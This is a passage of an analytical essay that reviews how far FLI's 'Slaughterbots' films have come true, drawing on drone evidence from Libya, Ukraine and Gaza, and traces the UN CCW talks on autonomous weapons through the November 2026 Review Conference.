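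FLI and its allies were much less careful. Tegmark, Russell and two colleagues wrote that "the red line of autonomous targeting of humans has now been crossed", as Tangermann reported in *Academics*. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, Russell wrote that Kargus had "autonomously" hunted down the retreating soldiers, although the experts had written "remotely".

The Future of Life Institute's *Real-Life Technologies that Prove Autonomous Weapons are Already Here* goes further. FLI describes an attack with "no known humans 'in the loop'", treating the lack of evidence of human involvement as evidence that there was none. It adds that the Kargu-2 has face recognition, which the experts' account of the attack doesn't mention, and concludes, "In other words, it's a Slaughterbot." FLI promises four examples but gives three. The other two are the Jaeger-C, a robot vehicle that the Australian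 army had ordered for demonstrations, and the American Reaper drone, which was getting AI for flying itself and recognising objects. Neither is an example of an autonomous weapon killing someone.

### How the word "slaughterbot" widened

By late 2021 FLI was using "slaughterbots" to mean much more than drones like the one in the chief executive's hand. Future of Life Institute's *An introduction to the issue of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* treats the word as another name for weapons that use AI to identify, select and kill people without human intervention. That definition can include the Kargu-2, which FLI says weighs 7 kilograms, as well as a robot dog or a vehicle with a machine gun. The weapon does not have to be small or cheap, recognise faces or attack in large numbers, although scale was Russell's stated reason for making the first film.

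Whether the film has come true therefore depends on what "slaughterbots" means. In the original sense it hasn't, because there is no public record of palm-sized drones that recognise their victims and kill them in swarms. It may have in FLI's later sense, depending on whether a few operators in Libya and Ukraine switched on their weapons' autonomous modes.

FLI still uses the Slaughterbots name and an urgent tone. It published another video, *Slaughterbots and the urgent fight to stop them* (2025), on 26 March 2025, and the headline of its campaign page is "Slaughterbots are here". Its own specialists have been more careful. In *Welcome back to The Autonomous Weapons Newsletter!*, Munro and Hehir (2026) told FLI's readers that outsiders cannot fully know how autonomously a weapon acted unless the military that used it confirms this. They suggested clues, such as an unusual number of attacks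 or the lack of a stable data link. This standard is sensible, and the Libyan attack doesn't meet it.

### The record to December 2026

Cheap mass production is the feature with the clearest parallel in real wars. Fuchs reported in an Austrian newspaper in November 2026 (*KI am Schlachtfeld*) that both sides in Ukraine were using drones en masse and increasingly flying them with AI. According to Prus in *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*, the drone software company Auterion says it has shipped more than 30,000 of its Skynode Strike kits to Ukraine. This is the manufacturer's count of deliveries and doesn't show how many attacks the kits guided. Russell was right that small attack drones would become plentiful, though they are larger than the film's and armies buy them mainly to fight other armies.

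Software now often helps with the last part of the flight as well. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found – hit. Already without an operator"), an October 2026 article for Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, Martyshchenko quotes a user who says the AI can see a target a kilometre away that he may not see himself. The software then guides the drone with a small square. The square suggests that somebody is still watching a screen, although the headline implies that there is no operator.

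Headlines about AI control can also refer to navigation rather than choosing targets. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) announces the "World's First AI-Controlled UGV Mission". The Ukrainian brigade was testing a system for autonomous navigation on an uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV).

Evidence that weapons select targets without a human is harder to find. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with autonomously guided drones, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. She does not say that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets. She also cites analysts who think Russia has been flying daytime raids partly to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks, which suggests that the systems are unfinished. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing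 the course of the Ukraine war*, reported that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warned in October that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year. He seems to see full autonomy as close but not yet here.

Swarming has advanced less than the word's popularity suggests. Jones wrote that the Israeli army used a swarm in Gaza in 2021 to "find, select and attack" Hamas militants. Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s lead in AI drone technology raises ethical questions* calls this the first use of such a swarm in battle, but adds that a person still has to trigger the lethal step in such weapons.

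In January 2026, Auterion announced that one operator in Florida had used three drones to destroy three targets at once. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, while software handled navigation, formation and guidance. The company called it the first true "one-to-many" lethal strike by small, expendable drones in a live-fire setting. Companies have an incentive to claim firsts, but if three drones under human authority were still worth announcing in 2026, the Gaza swarm was probably less independent than FLI implied. The test partly supports Russell's argument about pilots, because one person controlled three weapons, but the film's attackers launch thousands.

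Public evidence is weakest for drones that recognise named individuals. FLI's statement about the Kargu-2 concerns its equipment, and the UN experts describe no case of a drone recognising and killing a named person. Software that picks out people before anyone launches a weapon is a closer parallel to the film's attack on students. Longreads cites an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which reported that Israel's Lavender system chose human targets in Gaza from patterns in their behaviour, with "little human oversight". Lavender is a database tool, not a weapon, but it suggests that an army can automate the choice of victims without putting face recognition into a drone.

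Criminals and armed groups have taken up drones. Hambling lists Mexican cartels, Islamic State and Yemen's Houthis among the users of armed drones. In November 2021, attackers tried to kill Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, with a small drone carrying explosives. Jones classed these as uses of piloted drones and called them a sign of things to come. Tegmark told TNW that drug cartels would prefer slaughterbots if they cost no more than an AK-47, because the killers would no longer get caught.

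A pilot can already kill from a distance, so a small gang with remote controls could carry out the sequel's bank robbery and polling station shooting. This is a weakness of the film, because these scenes illustrate the spread of armed robots better than the danger of autonomy.

Some defences against drones have worked, though not all of them for long. In Libya, the Tripoli government's forces jammed Haftar's small reconnaissance drones, according to the UN experts. Scharre listed jamming as a countermeasure in 2017, and it has since become a reason to make drones more autonomous. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *Без GPS и постоянной связи* ("Without GPS or a constant link") that by September 2026 AI was helping drones and missiles to navigate, recognise targets and correct their course despite jamming. Other defences, such as lasers, do not depend on breaking a radio link. Kryzhanivska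 reported in November that a Ukrainian laser, the Blysk, had brought down its first jet-powered Geran, a Russian attack drone.

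## The UN talks and the films' influence, 2017 to 2026

### From the first formal talks to the 2021 Review Conference

Diplomats were discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva well before FLI made a film about them. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW's members held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up the Group of Governmental Experts.

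The Campaign showed "Slaughterbots" at a side event in November 2017, not at the group's own sessions, so the delegates who attended had chosen to watch campaign material. Neither Gizmodo nor Cussins reports the size of the audience.

In the official sessions, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, supported a ban. France and Germany proposed a political declaration that people must keep meaningful control over lethal attacks. Russell told Crowder that he didn't think the declaration had gained much momentum, though he understood that its sponsors didn't want to scare off countries wary of a treaty. He called the agreement to keep talking "a small victory", since any country could have prevented it.

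When Crowder asked who was most likely to obstruct the talks, Russell named Russia. He had the sense that the Russians wanted to develop whatever weapons they liked, although they said a treaty might get in the way of peaceful uses of AI. Russell called this "kind of nonsense", because the treaty against biological weapons hasn't stopped anyone from doing biology.

The next year went badly for the campaigners. On 23 November 2018, the CCW's annual meeting ran until 11:55 p.m. and ended with an agreement to continue talks in 2019, with less time and "no clear objective", according to a Campaign press release that FLI republished as *Handful of Countries* (2018). The full headline blamed the United States and Russia.

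FLI aimed its sequel at the Review Conference of December 2021, but released it so close to the opening that governments had little time to rethink their delegations' instructions. The conference ended on 17 December with an agreement "merely to continue discussions", as Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) put it. Amnesty International blamed Russian and American opposition. Both countries preferred a non-binding code of conduct, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*.

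Some campaigners began to look for a way to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Amnesty compared the situation to the one that led to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which willing states negotiated among themselves after the CCW failed to agree on a ban. Fortune (2021) reported that some people saw the latest failure as the best opportunity in years for effective international action. But no separate treaty negotiations followed, and within two years the expert group had a more promising task.

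### A text without a legal form

In November 2023, the CCW's members told the group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The wording allowed the experts to draft what might become a treaty, while Russia and the United States could still say that it wasn't one. The group's Dutch chairman called the wording "a carefully crafted formula" in a speech (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

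The chairman wrote a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The definition does not mention size, price or numbers, so it covers a large missile-defence battery as well as a palm-sized drone, and it does not reflect Russell's scalability argument. The group attached a warning that no part of the document had reached consensus until the whole document had.

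Meanwhile, supporters of a treaty took the subject to the UN General Assembly in New York, where a majority can pass a resolution even if a military power objects. The Assembly has adopted several resolutions that encourage further dialogue, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*. It passed Resolution 79/62 in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with Russia voting against. The resolution set up consultations open to every UN member, including those outside the CCW, and the Dutch chairman gave his speech for these consultations. Neither the resolutions nor the consultations oblige any state to give up a weapon, but the vote showed how isolated the firmest opponents were.

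In Geneva, supporters began to organise around the rolling text. In September 2025, Brazil told the expert group on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and that they were ready to start. Automated Decision Research tracks this support in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). It is the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, so it has an interest in high totals, but it explains how it counts. It counted 46 supporting states by the end of 2025. Another 26 joined in March 2026, many through a statement by the African members of the CCW, and four more joined in the late summer. By 4 September the total was 76, including 70 CCW members, a majority of the CCW's membership.

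Formal decisions lagged behind this support. At their annual meeting in November 2025, the CCW's members skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group. They did set the dates for the two remaining expert sessions and the next Review Conference.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of the chairman's remarks to a preparatory meeting. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 states had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. That is the entire membership of the CCW, but consensus means only that nobody present objected, and only 53 states had spoken for themselves in the formal meetings by the last morning. The consensus was still an achievement, because Russia and the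 United States, which had been among the most frequent speakers, let the report through.

Later that month FLI co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the ICRC, the UN human rights office and The Elders, a group of former statesmen. Ministers and UN officials there called for treaty negotiations to begin at the Review Conference in November.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

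Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference order negotiations on a binding treaty, to be finished within a year. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting talks. He, the ICRC and Pope Leo supported binding rules.

Most states wanted such rules too, but the published totals range from 76 to 130 because they measure different things:

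- Automated Decision Research's figure of 130 covers every state that has expressed general support for a binding instrument since its monitoring began. The CCW has only 128 members, so some of the 130 must be outside it and had no vote in Geneva.
- Its figure of 76 covers states willing to negotiate from the experts' text. Some of them had never explicitly backed a binding treaty.
- Stop Killer Robots counted 98 halfway through the conference. Its headline, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, makes them all supporters, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one.
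- The *Guardian* wrote of more than 100 states pushing for a new law, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

The *Guardian* lists European and NATO states, along with China and Iran, among those that supported or would accept a new protocol. It also lists Britain, France, Germany and Turkey, with Japan and South Korea, among the countries that resisted being bound and preferred a non-binding agreement. The lists probably overlap because the first includes governments that were open to a treaty but did not support one, and such governments could agree to negotiate while still hoping for a non-binding result.

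Russia and the United States both opposed a treaty mandate. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and argued that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons. The United States proposed five years of discussion about voluntary guidelines, as NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that the Russians were filibustering in bad faith, while the Americans were looking for wording that everyone could accept. JURIST blames both countries in its headline. That is fair as far as the treaty is concerned, because either country could have blocked it alone under the consensus rule.

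The last session went on all night. Egypt's delegation shouted at the chairman over the exclusion of several countries that aren't members of the CCW. At about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the negotiators reached a compromise. The expert group will meet for two more years, in 2027 and 2028, "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons. States will decide only at the end whether the instrument will be binding.

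This mandate is weak, but it goes a little further than the one from 2023, under which the experts had to formulate "elements of an instrument". They now have to write the instrument. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the mandate a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised it but conceded that it might fall short, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Campaigners were more critical, and one told NPR that it was a "nothing burger".

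The history of the CCW supports the pessimists. The *Guardian* noted that the convention has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, although it did add a protocol in 2003, mainly about clearing up explosives after a war. The new mandate also leaves the consensus rule in place, so a state that blocked a treaty in 2026 can block one again in 2028.

FLI responded the same day in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). Its chair, Max Tegmark, called the outcome "an empty agreement". He urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere, to an assembly where their voices will be heard", which seems to refer to the General Assembly.

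Tegmark also said that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians", which goes further than the evidence. NPR described the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with people still in control. The activists cited by the Associated Press said that drones able to strike independently had appeared only in "some select instances". Anna Hehir, who works on military AI at FLI, made a more defensible prediction to NPR, that the weapons will spread because, unlike nuclear weapons, they are easy for criminals and armed groups to buy or even make.

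A treaty negotiated elsewhere would at least be quick. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the *Guardian* that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. But Russia and the United States could decline to join, which would seriously hinder Russell's aim of keeping large quantities of the weapons off the market. He told Crowder that drone makers should have to check who their customers are and report large orders, as chemical companies do, and he thought industry's cooperation had been very important to the success of the chemical weapons treaty. A treaty can impose such duties only through the governments that join it. Without the main producers, it would have to work mostly by making the weapons disreputable.

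### What the films changed

The films won attention online and in the press, but the first film's title has been less successful as a name for the weapons. In November 2026, the Associated Press and NPR both used "killer robots" in their headlines, a phrase the Campaign had been using since 2013. "Slaughterbots" appeared in the coverage because Tegmark used it.

There is much less reason to credit the films with putting autonomous weapons on the diplomatic agenda. States had taken up the subject four years before the first film came out and had set up the expert group eleven months before. "Slaughterbots" could at most have helped keep it on the agenda. FLI's place beside six governments at the New York forum shows that officials took the organisation seriously by 2026, but FLI had also spent years on open letters, research and lobbying, and nothing suggests that the governments were there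 because of a film.

The timing suggests that the films did not have a large effect on states' positions. The Non-Aligned Movement called for a ban in the same week that Russell presented the first film. The talks then stalled in 2018 and again in 2021, when the films were newest. Support for negotiations grew rapidly in 2025 and 2026, once states had a text to support and drones were killing people in several wars. Brazil's delegate gave the second reason at the Review Conference, when he said that these were "not weapons of the future" and were already in use.

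The Russian ambassador's angry response to Russell in 2017 was not encouraging either. No delegate seems to have publicly named either film as a reason for a change of policy. The films may have moved some delegates who didn't mention it, since a diplomat has little to gain by crediting a government's position to a short film on YouTube. But that is a guess, and it doesn't show that the films shifted votes.

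The ICRC seems to have influenced the films on what a treaty should contain, since FLI took the sequel's demand from it. FLI may well have brought that demand to people who would never read an ICRC statement.

In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2020), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued that campaigners had borrowed their strategy from earlier efforts, such as the one against landmines, and that it was unlikely to work as well against autonomous weapons. A landmine is a particular kind of object, whereas autonomy is a function that many different weapons can have. "Slaughterbots" avoids this difficulty by showing autonomy in a small drone that viewers can easily picture and fear. The diplomats couldn't focus on a single weapon, and they ended up with a definition broad enough to worry armies that own missile-defence systems.

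Nobody appears to have tested either film in an experiment. A researcher could show "Slaughterbots" to a random half of a group and compare the two halves' views on a treaty, much as Carpenter did with the phrase "killer robots". Even a large effect would be weak evidence that the film influenced the UN talks in Geneva, where most governments, including Brazil's and Austria's, already favoured binding rules and a few military powers blocked them. To change the result, the films would have had to persuade Russia and the United States, and there is no sign that they did.

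### Russell's forecast

In December 2017, Russell told Crowder that the odds of a ban within ten years were "less than 50/50". The ten years end in December 2027. The expert group's new mandate runs through 2028, so a ban through the CCW will almost certainly come too late, if it comes at all. A separate treaty would probably be too late as well, because even if states had begun negotiating the day after the Review Conference, Docherty's 15 months would have ended in February 2028.

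Russell was also right that Russia would be the main obstacle, and right to hope that support for a ban would become more normal over time. But he was too optimistic about what might happen in the meantime. He could imagine "an informal moratorium", in which countries adopted something like the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. He hoped this might buy time to work on a treaty. Instead, armies in Ukraine have been adding autonomy to their drones as fast as they can make it work.

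He also suggested a partial ban that would cover anti-personnel weapons but still allow autonomy in submarine warfare and aerial combat. The ICRC and FLI now want something close to this, and the experts could write it into their text by 2028. Stop Killer Robots complained in November that the new mandate delays this prohibition.
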